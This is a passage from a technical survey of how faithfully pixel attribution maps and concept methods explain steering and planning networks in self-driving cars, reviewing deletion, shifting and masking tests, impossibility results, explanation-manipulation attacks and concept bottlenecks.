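where p is the previous command and v(x) a command derived from the image. If p is 0.010 per metre and v(x) is 0.012, the output is 0.0101, of which the image supplies only 0.0006, or about 6%. With p held fixed, Integrated Gradients gives each pixel exactly one twentieth of the score it would have in a network that used v(x) alone. After rescaling by the maximum, the two maps are identical. The lane edges look equally bright whether the image determines the whole command or almost none of it.

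The same calculation applies to speed and acceleration. A planner can predict much of a car's path over the next few seconds from its current motion, especially on a straight road. A good score on recorded drives is therefore weak evidence that the planner used the cameras, and a sensible-looking pixel map adds little to that evidence.

Scoring the previous command, speed and route command separately solves part of the problem. Their scores can appear as bars beside the image, in the same unit as the sum of the pixel scores. In the example, the bar for the previous command would show 0.0095 and the total for the image would be 0.0006, if both baselines give zero. A baseline for speed is harder to choose, because zero means a stationary car and the average speed means ordinary driving.

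*Driving the Wrong Way* looks for the ego state inside the network instead. It trains simple linear models to predict speed, acceleration and route command from the features its sparse autoencoder finds just before the planner scores the candidate paths. It tests these models on recordings not used in training, to prevent them from succeeding by memorising a drive. This method can show that the information is present at that point, but not how strongly the chosen path depends on it.

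A more direct comparison would be to train the same planner once with its cameras and once with only the ego state. If the two versions score about the same on a benchmark, the benchmark offers little evidence that the camera images matter. It would then take a separate test to show whether the lane edges highlighted in the full version's pixel maps are the reason for its plans.

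## Testing whether a map reflects what the network uses

Randomising a network's weights shows whether a map depends on what the network has learned, but not whether the bright regions affect the command. To find that out, an engineer has to alter those regions and record how the output changes.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test ranks the pixels by their attribution scores, then replaces more and more of them with a neutral fill such as grey, starting with the highest-ranked, and runs the network again at each step. If the highest-ranked pixels are the ones that matter to a classifier, the score of the predicted class falls quickly. An insertion test starts from a fully masked image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so the score should rise quickly. The usual summary of either test is the area under the class-score curve, which should be small for deletion and large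 for insertion.

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that the result depends on the fill, the replacement method and the step size. Neither test checks whether the network processes a masked image the same way as the original. A steering network that normally follows the lane line might follow the car ahead once the line is masked. The steering command would then hardly change, and the deletion test would give a poor score to a map that correctly highlights the line.

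Insertion also tends to favour broad maps, according to *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026), a study of networks that outline objects in images. The paper therefore doesn't rank by insertion alone. The same bias seems likely for driving. A few pixels scattered across the frame can be enough to show which way the road bends, so a diffuse steering map could score better than one that marks only the lane line.

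### What changes for a steering command

Masking the important pixels should lower a classifier's score, but it can push a steering command either way. *BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024), a benchmark for models that use tabular data, therefore measures the absolute change in a regression output and ranks inputs by the absolute value of their attributions. In the paper's example, a model that predicts diamond prices, removing inputs in this order had the largest effect at the start, as it should. When inputs were ranked by signed attribution, the effect was large at both ends of the ranking, where the most positive and most negative attributions lie.

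Ranking regions by absolute score can mislead on a steering network, because opposing contributions cancel. In an invented frame with a command of 0.005 per metre, the left marking contributes +0.008, the right marking −0.006 and a kerb +0.003, and masking a region removes exactly its contribution. Masking both markings, the two highest-ranked regions, changes the command by 0.002, while masking the kerb alone changes it by 0.003.

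| Masked regions | Command | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | |
| Left marking | −0.003 | −0.008 |
| Left and right markings | 0.003 | −0.002 |
| Both markings and the kerb | 0 | −0.005 |
| Left marking and kerb | −0.006 | −0.011 |
| Right marking | 0.011 | +0.006 |

Masking the map's two highest-ranked regions together changes the command by only 0.002, even though the map is exactly right. It is safer to mask the regions with positive scores in one run and those with negative scores in another. In the example, the command then moves 0.011 to the left in one run and 0.006 to the right in the other. This also tests the map's signs, because reversing them would reverse the predicted movements.

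The change should be reported in the output's own unit, because percentages would let frames of nearly straight driving dominate the average. Sithakoul and colleagues instead rescale all outputs to between 0 and 1, which makes datasets comparable but removes the unit.

Their benchmark includes Integrated Gradients and DeepLift on the same small regression network, which predicts diamond prices from nine inputs. The table shows how much the prediction changes, on the rescaled range, when the test removes the most important inputs and when it keeps only those. Shapley value sampling estimates each input's average effect over many random combinations of inputs.

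| Method | Most important inputs removed (higher is better) | Only most important inputs kept (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.110 | 0.068 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.105 | 0.068 |
| DeepLift | 0.086 | 0.098 |
| Gradient | 0.077 | 0.110 |

Integrated Gradients does nearly as well as the much slower sampling method, and DeepLift does worse. But DeepLift has the best score on monotonicity, another measure of fidelity in the same benchmark. These results come from a table with nine columns rather than an image with 13,200 pixels, so they are only weak evidence about steering networks.

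The fill that replaces deleted pixels needs as much care as an attribution method's baseline, because using similar values for both can hide what the map leaves out. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives dark asphalt almost no attribution, even if the network uses it. A deletion test that paints pixels black barely changes the asphalt, so it can't detect this omission, though a grey or blurred fill might.

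### Masked frames and fair comparisons

A road scene with grey patches is unlike any frame in the training data. The command may change because the network responds to the edges of a patch or treats a dark rectangle as a vehicle, rather than because the information underneath is missing.

*Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own deletion tests and also reports that a map's deletion score depended on how strongly the detector had originally responded to the pedestrian. Even among detections of similar strength, maps of the same detector scored worse on one driving dataset (PIE) than on another (JAAD). The paper recommends validating explanations separately for each domain where a system operates. The strength of a steering command probably matters in a similar way, because the large command for a sharp bend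 can fall further than the small one for a straight road. Engineers should compare methods on frames with similar commands, and repeat the test in the city if they first ran it on the highway.

A deletion curve also needs a point of comparison, and Sithakoul and colleagues use random scores for each method. For images, the random regions should have the same size and shape as the bright regions of the map, because a solid patch hides more than the same number of scattered pixels.

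A harder control would be an average map from other drives, which marks the usual positions of the lane edges without using the current frame. If masking those positions changes the command as much as masking the brightest regions of the frame's own map, the test gives no evidence that the map's frame-specific details are correct. This control matters most for driving networks because their maps are repetitive, but none of the driving studies below reports it.

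### Moving regions instead of masking them

In their 2017 test of PilotNet, Bojarski and colleagues moved parts of the image sideways instead of using grey patches. They selected all pixels where the VisualBackProp mask exceeded a threshold and widened these regions by 30 pixels. They then made three kinds of test image by shifting only the salient regions, only the background, or the whole image, over a range of distances. For each shift, they recorded the median change in the predicted 1/r over 200 images.

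Shifting the salient regions changed the steering command in proportion to the distance, by almost as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect. This is some of the best evidence on fidelity for a driving regressor, because the test measures the steering output itself and engineers know which way the command should move. If the whole scene moves to the right, the car has to steer right to keep its place in the lane. With masking, engineers don't have an expected direction to check against.

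Widening the salient regions weakens the result. Bojarski and colleagues did this because neurons in the deeper layers cover a large area of the image, and they chose the amount by experiment. If they widened the regions in every direction at PilotNet's input resolution, a single bright pixel would become a patch 61 pixels across, in an image only 66 pixels high. The salient regions could then include much of the road, and almost any map with a few bright spots on the road might pass the test. The paper does not report what share of the image was shifted, or the effect of shifting random regions of the same size.

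The partly shifted images are also less natural than the fully shifted ones. PilotNet's training data included shifted images, but not lane lines shifted over a fixed background. The median can hide frames in which the background mattered, such as those with a rare roadside distraction.

The same test would work for Integrated Gradients, DeepLift or LRP. An engineer could select the same share of pixels from each method's map, shift them by the same distance and compare the changes in curvature. If the selected areas were widened only slightly or not at all, the test would also distinguish a precise map from a diffuse one.

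### Filtering attention regions

Kim and Canny tested individual regions instead of all the highlighted pixels together. Their steering network assigns an attention weight to each cell of a 10 by 20 grid over the camera image, and the weights add up to one. To turn this grid into separate regions, they enlarged it to the size of the image and drew 500 random points, with more points where the attention was high. A clustering algorithm grouped nearby points, both within a frame and across successive frames, and discarded isolated ones. They outlined each cluster, set all pixels inside it to zero, and measured how much worse the steering prediction became.

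On the Comma.ai dataset, about seven hours of highway and city driving, 62% of the attended regions had no effect by this test. The share was 58% on about an hour of highway driving from a Hyundai research centre. Kim and Canny removed these regions from the maps they would show to a user. They compare the network's attention to peripheral vision, which people use to detect something before looking directly at it to identify it. The network may attend to bushes because road signs often stand in similar places, but then not use the bushes.

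The finding is a serious warning about raw attention maps, but the exact percentages depend on how large an effect had to be to count, which the paper does not state. The paper also measures a loss of accuracy rather than a change in the command. If masking a region moved the command from two degrees too far left to two degrees too far right, the error would stay the same, and the region would seem to have no effect.

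Masking one region at a time also misses substitutes. If the network can steer by either of two lane lines, masking only one would have little effect, and both would be counted as unused. The share of truly unused regions may therefore be lower than 62%. Masking pairs of regions would help, but each pair needs its own pass through the network, and the number of pairs grows quickly, with 45 pairs for ten regions.

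Attention weights differ from attribution scores, so these percentages do not apply to Integrated Gradients, DeepLift or LRP. The filter can still be used with these methods, because an engineer could cluster the bright pixels of any map and keep only the regions whose removal changes the curvature by more than a fixed amount.

### Pixel maps against object masking

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of Integrated Gradients with other methods on driving networks. Their dataset has 500 two-frame clips, each labeled with which of three actions are available: accelerating, steering left and steering right. For example, only accelerating is available on a road with a solid yellow line on the left and vehicles on the right.

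They trained three networks on these clips. Two of them, LRCN-18 and LRCN-50, process each frame with a residual network of 18 or 50 layers and combine the frames with a recurrent layer. The third, 3D-CNN, uses convolutions over space and time together. For each network, they computed maps with Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and the plain gradient. They also scored whole objects by masking the bounding box of one vehicle, lane, pedestrian or traffic light at a time and using the resulting change in the prediction as the object's score.

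The fidelity test masks the most important part of the image and uses the F1 score to compare the new predictions with the original ones. The score is 1 when they agree completely. Objects cannot be masked pixel by pixel, so only some mask sizes occur, and Zhang and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the results for those sizes. They then computed the area under each curve for masks covering 1% to 60% of the image, since objects rarely fill more. A smaller area under the curve means that the predictions changed more.

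| Network | Object masking | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN-18 | 30.94 | 32.01 | 41.10 | 44.27 |
| LRCN-50 | 40.01 | 42.18 | 47.30 | 46.37 |
| 3D-CNN | 33.41 | 38.97 | 38.64 | 39.37 |

The highest possible area is about 59, so the 32.01 for Integrated Gradients on LRCN-18 corresponds to an average F1 score of about 0.54. Integrated Gradients was clearly the best of the three pixel methods on the two recurrent networks, but all three were almost equal on the 3D network. These values are hard to judge without a curve for random masking.

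Object masking scored highest on all three networks, but it resembles the test used to score it. The method ranks objects by how much masking them changes the prediction, and the test measures how much masking the top-ranked objects changes the prediction. Zhang and colleagues recognise this similarity, but they use it to explain the method's high fidelity rather than to question the comparison. In the segmentation study, a method that intervenes on image regions also scored best on deletion.

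The shape of the masks also favours objects. Solid boxes covering 23% of the image can hide three vehicles completely, while scattered pixels covering the same area may leave all three recognisable. A fairer test would use masks of the same shape for both kinds of explanation, for instance by ranking the boxes by the sum of the pixel scores inside each one.

Zhang and colleagues also asked five licensed drivers to rate how convincing the maps were on a scale from 1 to 5. At least three drivers rated each example.

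| Network | Object masking | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN-18 | 4.20 | 3.31 | 3.25 | 3.43 |
| LRCN-50 | 3.52 | 2.74 | 2.91 | 2.99 |
| 3D-CNN | 3.82 | 3.17 | 3.20 | 3.24 |

Among the pixel methods, the drivers liked the plain gradient best on every network, although it had the worst fidelity on two of them. They rated Integrated Gradients lowest on LRCN-50, where its fidelity was the best of the three. The differences are small and there were only five drivers, but the ratings can't replace a fidelity test. In another task, the drivers saw only the highlighted parts of a scene and judged which actions were available. With object masking, their answers matched those for the full image 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points more often than with the best pixel method.

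All these networks output action labels, so the results don't establish which method is best for a steering regressor. A yes-or-no label changes only when the network's output crosses the decision threshold, whereas even small changes in output alter a steering command. Repeating the test on PilotNet would require replacing the F1 score with the absolute change in curvature and plotting separate curves for shifts to the left and right.

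### Sufficiency and necessity for a planned path

Yang and colleagues extend the same idea to planners by using the distance between trajectories, one of several ways to get a single number from a plan. Let ŷ be the plan for the full images, ŷ(S) the plan when the planner sees only the set of image patches S, and ŷ(V∖S) the plan when it sees everything except S. They define two scores:

sufficiency(S) = −‖ŷ(S) − ŷ‖

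necessity(S) = ‖ŷ(V∖S) − ŷ‖

Sufficiency is at most zero, which it reaches when the patches in S alone reproduce the plan. The method searches for patches that raise a weighted sum of the two. It first ranks groups of neighbouring patches, then the patches within each group. Each patch's score is how much adding it raises the sum.

They compared this search with two other methods on 1,000 samples from nuScenes, a driving dataset with six cameras. RISE masks random parts of the images, and EAGLE is a slower, more exhaustive search. The table gives the results for three planners.

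| Planner | Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | RISE | 0.652 | 0.424 | 320 |
| | EAGLE | 0.813 | 0.151 | 1,289 |
| | Their search | 0.769 | 0.210 | 268 |
| UniAD | RISE | 0.735 | 0.340 | 1,539 |
| | EAGLE | 0.876 | 0.153 | 6,361 |
| | Their search | 0.776 | 0.154 | 1,270 |
| GenAD | RISE | 0.594 | 0.252 | 203 |
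| | EAGLE | 0.836 | 0.082 | 658 |
| | Their search | 0.778 | 0.109 | 174 |

Both searches optimise nearly the same quantities that insertion and deletion measure, so their good scores are partly a result of their design, as with object masking. The comparison includes no gradient-based method, so it doesn't show how well Integrated Gradients would do on these planners. The faster search takes about 3 to 21 minutes per map, whereas a gradient method would need only backward passes.

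### Concentrated maps and planning risk

Yang and colleagues then used their maps to predict which plans would be bad. They suspected that a planner relying on a few small regions would be fragile, because a reflection or a passing truck could hide them. To measure concentration, they computed the entropy

H = −Σ p log p

where p is a pixel's share of the total absolute attribution over all six cameras. Entropy is 0 if all the attribution falls on one pixel and about 16 if it is spread evenly over all six images. They added the spatial variance within each camera image, which is low when the attribution lies close together, and a Gini coefficient for the imbalance between cameras. The coefficient is 0 if all cameras have equal shares and 5/6 if one of the six has everything.

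They tested these statistics on the 150 scenes of the nuScenes validation set, using two signs of risk. Trajectory error is the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took. A predicted collision means that the car's outline would overlap an annotated object at one or more planned positions. The table shows the rank correlation for trajectory error and the AUROC for collisions. The AUROC is the chance that a plan with a collision gets a higher risk score than one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

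| Predictor | Trajectory error: BridgeAD, UniAD, GenAD | Collision: BridgeAD, UniAD, GenAD |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.285, 0.219, 0.035 | 0.721, 0.691, 0.606 |
| Spatial variance | 0.093, 0.197, 0.298 | 0.615, 0.678, 0.718 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.144, 0.128, 0.048 | 0.647, 0.628, 0.602 |
| All three | 0.310, 0.299, 0.307 | 0.768, 0.770, 0.765 |
| Number of visible objects | 0.109, 0.031, 0.223 | 0.609, 0.552, 0.624 |
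| Number, spread and balance of objects | 0.137, 0.034, 0.231 | 0.611, 0.552, 0.635 |

Together, the three statistics have a correlation of about 0.30 with trajectory error and an AUROC of about 0.77 for collisions. The results held up on scenes Yang and colleagues had not used to fit their models. They were weaker but still present with RISE maps, with AUROCs of 0.642 to 0.728. The object counts do much worse, so the maps reflect more than how crowded a scene is.

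A correlation of 0.30 is still weak. The researchers flagged the 10% of unseen samples with the highest predicted error, and about 40% of these were among the worst 10%, compared with the 10% expected by chance. About six in ten warnings were therefore false, and the method missed about six in ten bad plans.

They interpret the result as a link between over-reliance and risk, in which concentrated maps go with worse plans. On this reading, a diffuse map may come from a planner that uses many parts of the scene and loses little when one of them is hidden, so it is not a fault in itself. The evidence for this reading has gaps. The paper adjusts the signs of all its published correlations so that higher values mean more risk, which hides the original direction of each effect. Its discussion also lists spatially diffuse reliance among the patterns that can accompany high risk. For GenAD, entropy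 was almost unrelated to trajectory error.

The finding also does not apply to every diffuse map. Gradient noise raises entropy too, so a noisy Integrated Gradients map from a straight road could look like the map of a robust planner. Entropy would need to be tested with each new method before anyone uses it as a warning signal there.

Yang and colleagues also checked ten features of the scene, such as the car's speed and the number of objects within five metres. Speed alone had a correlation of 0.399 with UniAD's trajectory error, higher than that of all three map statistics together. Adding the map statistics to the ten features raised the correlation for this planner from 0.405 to 0.478, so the maps added some information about the error beyond speed and the other features.

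For the other two planners, the models that combine all ten features did unexpectedly badly. GenAD's had an AUROC of 0.477 for collisions, while speed alone reached 0.648. A model fitted to ten features should normally do about as well as its best single feature, so these models may be a poor comparison and could make the map statistics look more useful than they are.

### Predicting steering failures

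In an earlier paper, *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang tried to predict steering errors from whole maps instead of summary statistics. They computed VisualBackProp masks for a PilotNet that they had trained only weakly, so that it would make enough mistakes to learn from. They then trained a second network of the same design to predict the first network's steering error from the masks, and trained another version on the camera images for comparison.

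An error of more than five degrees counted as unsafe. The table shows the share of unsafe frames that each version detected.

| Steering wheel angle | From masks | From camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

The masks helped mainly in gentle steering, where they more than doubled the detection rate, and made no difference in sharp turns. But the paper doesn't report false alarms, and a system that raised an alarm in every frame would detect every error. The paper describes the results as preliminary.

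Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, treat unusual attention maps as a sign of unexpected conditions. They tested this in a driving simulator with bad weather, poor lighting and deliberately introduced faults. Their system predicted 98% of the failures, up to three seconds in advance. This result is much stronger than the other two, but the failures were simulated, and fog or darkness may alter a map in an obvious way.

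A map can help predict a driving network's errors without accurately showing what the network uses. VisualBackProp masks, for example, don't depend on the steering command, yet they can help predict its error. An unusual mask may only mean that the camera is showing an unusual scene, so predicting an error from a mask doesn't prove that the bright regions caused it.

### What open-loop tests leave out

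The masking and shifting experiments above, and Yang and colleagues' test of risk, are open-loop. The network receives recorded images and its output never moves a car, so each new frame shows the result of the human driver's steering.

An open-loop test makes it hard to judge whether an effect matters, because it records the change in the command but not whether the network would later correct it. Suppose masking a lane marking changes the commanded curvature by 0.001 per metre. At 20 metres per second, a car that keeps this extra curvature for two seconds drifts about 0.8 metres sideways, which could take it over the edge of its lane. But if the network were controlling the car, the drift would appear in the next frames and the network might correct it.

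The measures of risk have similar limits. A plan that gives a parked van an extra metre of room has a larger trajectory error than one that copies the human driver, though it may be safer. Predicted collisions are based on the recorded positions of other road users, who might have braked or moved aside. The strong link between speed and UniAD's error also fits a criticism cited by Yang and colleagues that planners can do well on nuScenes by continuing the car's present motion. Yang and colleagues warn against treating an AUROC of 0.77 as a safety certificate and recommend closed-loop tests, in which the network's own commands determine what it sees next.

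A simulator could combine such a drive with a test of the map. An engineer could remove a lane marking from the simulated road, rather than mask it in the image, and record whether the car still keeps to its lane. The frames would contain no grey patches, and the marking would stay absent from every viewpoint. But simulated images differ from real video, so a network trained on real roads might use different cues in the simulator.

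## What pixel maps leave unexplained, and the alternatives

Even a map that passes a masking test shows only where the attribution lies. An engineer may also need to know how the command would change in a slightly different scene, which property of a bright region the network used, and how the network turned that property into a command.

### The same score for different behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether attribution scores reveal how a model behaves near a given input. Its main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

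Three invented steering models show the problem. Their only input is the brightness x of a lane line, which is 0.6 in the current frame and 0 in the baseline. All three output 0 for the baseline.

| Model | Command as x rises from 0 | Command at x = 0.6 | Score | Effect of a slightly brighter line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises with a slope of 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.006 | Sharper right turn |
| B | Rises with a slope of 0.02 up to x = 0.4, then falls with a slope of 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.006 | Gentler right turn |
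| C | Rises with a slope of 0.02 up to x = 0.3, then stays level | 0.006 | 0.006 | None |

With a single input, completeness alone fixes the score at 0.006. A positive score therefore doesn't mean that more brightness would turn the car further right. Two models can also get different scores even if they behave identically around x = 0.6, because they differ near the baseline.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the same thing happens with many inputs. For any score and any two behaviours someone might want to tell apart, such as a rising and a falling output, there are models that show each behaviour and get that score. Anyone who judges the behaviour from the score alone will, in the worst case, have a false-alarm rate at least as high as their detection rate, which is no better than flipping a coin.

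The theorem has two conditions. First, the input must be able to vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline must lie outside the small range of changes being considered. A black baseline lies outside that range for bright lane paint, but perhaps not for nearly black asphalt. Second, the class of models must be rich enough to combine the chosen behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size are rich enough.

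The theorem covers scores that depend only on the function a network computes, so it does not directly apply to DeepLift and LRP, whose scores also depend on how the network computes that function. But DeepLift is complete in simple networks, so it would also give all three steering models a score of 0.006.

The theorem covers every model in the class, including ones that training would never produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked how well the scores predicted whether the input mattered and in which direction the output changed. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

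The image result is weaker evidence against driving maps than it seems, because each test changed a single pixel, which rarely has much effect on an image classifier. Engineers usually ask about a whole lane line or vehicle. The theorem extends to groups of inputs, but the experiments did not test image regions, and all the image networks were classifiers.

Some questions escape the theorem. The plain gradient correctly describes sufficiently small changes, and most attribution methods are accurate for linear models. An engineer can also skip attribution and run the network repeatedly on altered inputs. To find out whether changes of up to δ in one pixel can move the output by at least ε, Bilodeau and colleagues give a random search whose detection rate after n runs is

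1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where L is the fastest rate at which the output can change with the input. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs are enough for a detection rate of 92%. For ten pixels together, they calculate that a rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs, and the number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. This rules out a complete search over a camera image. But an engineer could vary a few meaningful quantities, such as the contrast of a lane line or the distance to a vehicle. The shifting test on PilotNet was a search of this kind with one quantity.

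*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the inputs are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels on a lane line are. Attribution methods also often disagree in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

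### Changing the map but not the output

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to photographs so that the attribution maps matched a chosen target, while the network's output hardly changed. They gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat, and made another image's map spell out a sentence saying it had been manipulated.

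They adjusted the pixels step by step to reduce

‖h(x̃) − t‖² + γ‖f(x̃) − f(x)‖²

where x is the original image, x̃ the altered one, h the attribution map, t the target map and f the network. The first term brings the map closer to the target, the second keeps the output where it was, and γ sets the balance between them. Since the slope of a ReLU network is constant within each linear piece, the search often has no direction to follow. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replaced the ReLUs with a smooth approximation during the search, then tested the altered image on the original network.

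The attack worked on all six methods tested, which included Integrated Gradients and LRP (with the α = 1, β = 0 rule in most layers) but not DeepLift. In 100 runs per method on VGG16, no image changed class, and the median change in the output was about 0.001.

The images that give the same output form a surface in the space of all possible images, and the gradient is perpendicular to this surface. Where the surface curves sharply, a small change to the image that keeps the output the same can turn the gradient in a very different direction.

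An extreme case is a network that outputs the larger of two lane-line strengths, max(x₁, x₂). At (1, 0.99) its gradient is (1, 0), and at (0.99, 1) it is (0, 1). The output is 1 both times, but the attribution jumps from one line to the other. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline makes the same jump, because the stronger line stays stronger along the whole path.

As a remedy, Dombrowski and colleagues compute the map on a copy of the network in which a smooth function replaces each ReLU:

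softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)), with β around 1

If the network in the example computes the maximum as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the smoothed gradient is about (0.5, 0.5) at both points, so the map no longer changes abruptly between them. But the smoothed network outputs 1.69 at these points instead of 1. The map is steadier partly because it describes a slightly different network from the one that drives the car.

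*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes reducing the curvature during training instead. This makes the maps more robust but cannot be applied to a finished network without retraining it. The paper also describes earlier work that changed a network's weights to alter its maps while keeping its outputs nearly the same. A supplier could in principle use this technique to make a faulty driving network look harmless.

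Nobody appears to have published such an attack on a steering network. It would have to limit changes in the output more tightly than the attacks on classifiers did, because a curvature of 0.001 per metre is already a bend with a one-kilometre radius. It also requires control over individual pixels, so a map is unlikely to match a chosen target by accident on the road. The risk is greater in an audit when the person who supplies the images or the network has an interest in the result.

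### Places, properties and rules

When a pixel map highlights a vehicle, the network may be responding to any of several properties, such as the vehicle's distance or its brake lights. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard found several features inside a planner that respond to a car in front but differ in how sensitive they are to its distance, type and colour. A pixel map could mark the same car for all of them. Scoring whole objects by masking them makes a map easier to read but still doesn't show which property mattered.

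Some properties have no clear location. Lighting and weather affect the whole frame, and a feature may respond to the layout of a scene rather than to any one object. Motzkus and Bernhard add that a feature can respond to everything except a certain object. They also saw high attribution in the centre of the image for one planner, GTRS. This probably came from the planner's convolutional layers and could hide the real signal.

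A map also cannot mark something that is missing. GTRS has a separate output for traffic-light compliance, which is highest when the scene has no traffic light. No pixels correspond to the missing light. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest making such outputs respond to violations instead, so that a high value would correspond to visible evidence.

Engineers may know which property a model responds to without knowing the rule it has learned. One of the features that affect GTRS's traffic-light output responds to a car close in front. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to a correlation in the training data, where a car close ahead often coincides with an intersection or traffic light. A map for this output could highlight the car, and most viewers would find that sensible, but the same rule could mislead the planner at a red light with no other cars around. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*,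 attributions are causal effects only under certain assumptions about how the data arose, and researchers rarely state those assumptions.

### Concepts found inside a planner

Motzkus and Bernhard looked for these features with a sparse autoencoder. The GTRS planner computes a set of numbers for each candidate path just before scoring it. Leaving the planner's weights unchanged, they trained the autoencoder to reconstruct these numbers from 256 features, of which only 64 can be active at once. This limit encourages each feature to represent a simpler pattern than an ordinary neuron does. To interpret a feature, they looked at the scenes that activated it most.

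The researchers also used LRP in two steps. They first divided the score of the chosen path among the features. Then, to make a separate pixel map for each feature, they set the relevance of all the other features to zero and passed the remaining relevance back to the camera image. In one scene, a feature for yellow markings at left turns was highly active but had negative relevance for the chosen path, which went straight on. An ordinary pixel map might highlight the yellow markings without showing that they favoured a left turn.

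To link the features to the planner's outputs, Motzkus and Bernhard multiplied the output's gradient with respect to each feature by the feature's difference from its average value. This is also gradient attribution, with the average as the baseline and concepts in place of pixels, so saturation can still hide an effect. But with only 256 features, they could check the strongest candidates directly by setting each one to its average and measuring how much the output changed.

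They then switched off three features that seemed to harm the planner's decisions and tested it on NAVSIM. The overall score, EPDMS, combines route progress, safety and compliance with driving rules. Higher is better for every measure in the table.

| Measure | All features on | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
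| Sufficient time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

Adding the autoencoder lowered the score from 0.524 to 0.496, so the improvement over the original planner is about 0.07. The improvement is direct evidence that the features affect the planner's choices, and a pixel map alone cannot provide such evidence.

The result is weaker evidence that the engineers understood the planner. Motzkus and Bernhard do not state what the three features represent or compare the result with switching off three random features. The autoencoder's settings also affected the score. A version with 1,024 features, 128 of them active, reached 0.552 with nothing switched off, which is better than the original planner. Progress fell, so some of the gain may come from generally more cautious driving. NAVSIM is an open-loop benchmark, so the modified planner still needs a closed-loop test.

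### A concept layer tested in a real car

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) started from named concepts, such as "Approaching stopped vehicle" and "Close to cyclist", whereas a sparse autoencoder finds features that engineers then have to interpret. Their planner receives a list of detected objects and other scene data instead of camera images, and it scores candidate paths by how human-like they are. To build their concept-wrapper network (CW-Net), they replaced the planner's last layer with a concept classifier and a new scoring layer that uses only the classifier's output. They trained only these two parts.

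In simulation, CW-Net's driving scores were within 1% of the original planner's, but its concepts were often wrong about the scene. Precision was 23%, so about three in four detections were false alarms, and the F1 score was 0.31. Since the car drove almost as before, the concept values probably carry information that their names don't describe. The names can therefore mislead, even though the path scores do depend on these values, as Kenny and colleagues claim.

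The team then tested CW-Net in a real car on closed sites with an experienced safety driver, who could see the concept values on a screen. In three situations, the explanations corrected the driver's beliefs.

| Behaviour | Driver's first belief | Concept values | What the follow-up showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car stopped near a pick-up zone | The zone caused the stop | High for being close to another vehicle | The car moved again once it was farther from the parked vehicles |
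| The car stopped next to a traffic cone | The cone caused the stop | High for a stopped vehicle ahead, though there was none | The car stopped at the same place without the cone |
| The car stopped for a cyclist | The planner reacted to the cyclist | Below 1% for a cyclist | A rule-based backup system had stopped the car |

The driver noticed the low value for the cyclist and began the tests at lower speeds. This caution was justified because the planner had no suitable input features for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the rider.

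Kenny and colleagues repeated the three situations in an online study with 120 people. One group received CW-Net's explanations and the other generic ones, and both then rated how far they agreed with the driver's mistaken belief. Agreement averaged 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 with the generic ones, a large difference.

The study shows that the explanations can lead people to give up a wrong belief. It does not show that people can then predict what the car will do in a new situation, which would be a better test of understanding. The road tests also covered only a few situations, chosen by the researchers. Still, no comparable evidence seems to exist for pixel maps. The five drivers in Zhang and colleagues' study did not have to predict what a particular car would do next.

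CW-Net showed that the planner had detected a stopped vehicle near the cone, but not why. An engineer could apply Integrated Gradients or DeepLift to the value of that concept to look for the inputs that raised it.

### Concept scores for steering

In *Driving through the Concept Gridlock*, Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues (2023) built concepts into a network that uses camera video to predict the steering angle and the distance to the vehicle ahead, both continuous values. An existing image-text model scores how well each frame matches 643 sentences describing traffic scenes, some written by GPT-3.5 and others taken from descriptions in the nuScenes dataset. A transformer then predicts the outputs from these scores and the car's past speed, steering angles and distances. Researchers call this design a concept bottleneck because all information from the image has to pass through the named concepts.

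The table gives the mean absolute errors on a dataset of mostly highway driving. The other two rows use ordinary image features with the same transformer.

| Image features | Steering, trained alone | Distance, trained alone | Steering, trained together | Distance, trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 1.83 |
| ResNet | 0.03 | 3.79 | 0.37 | 4.11 |
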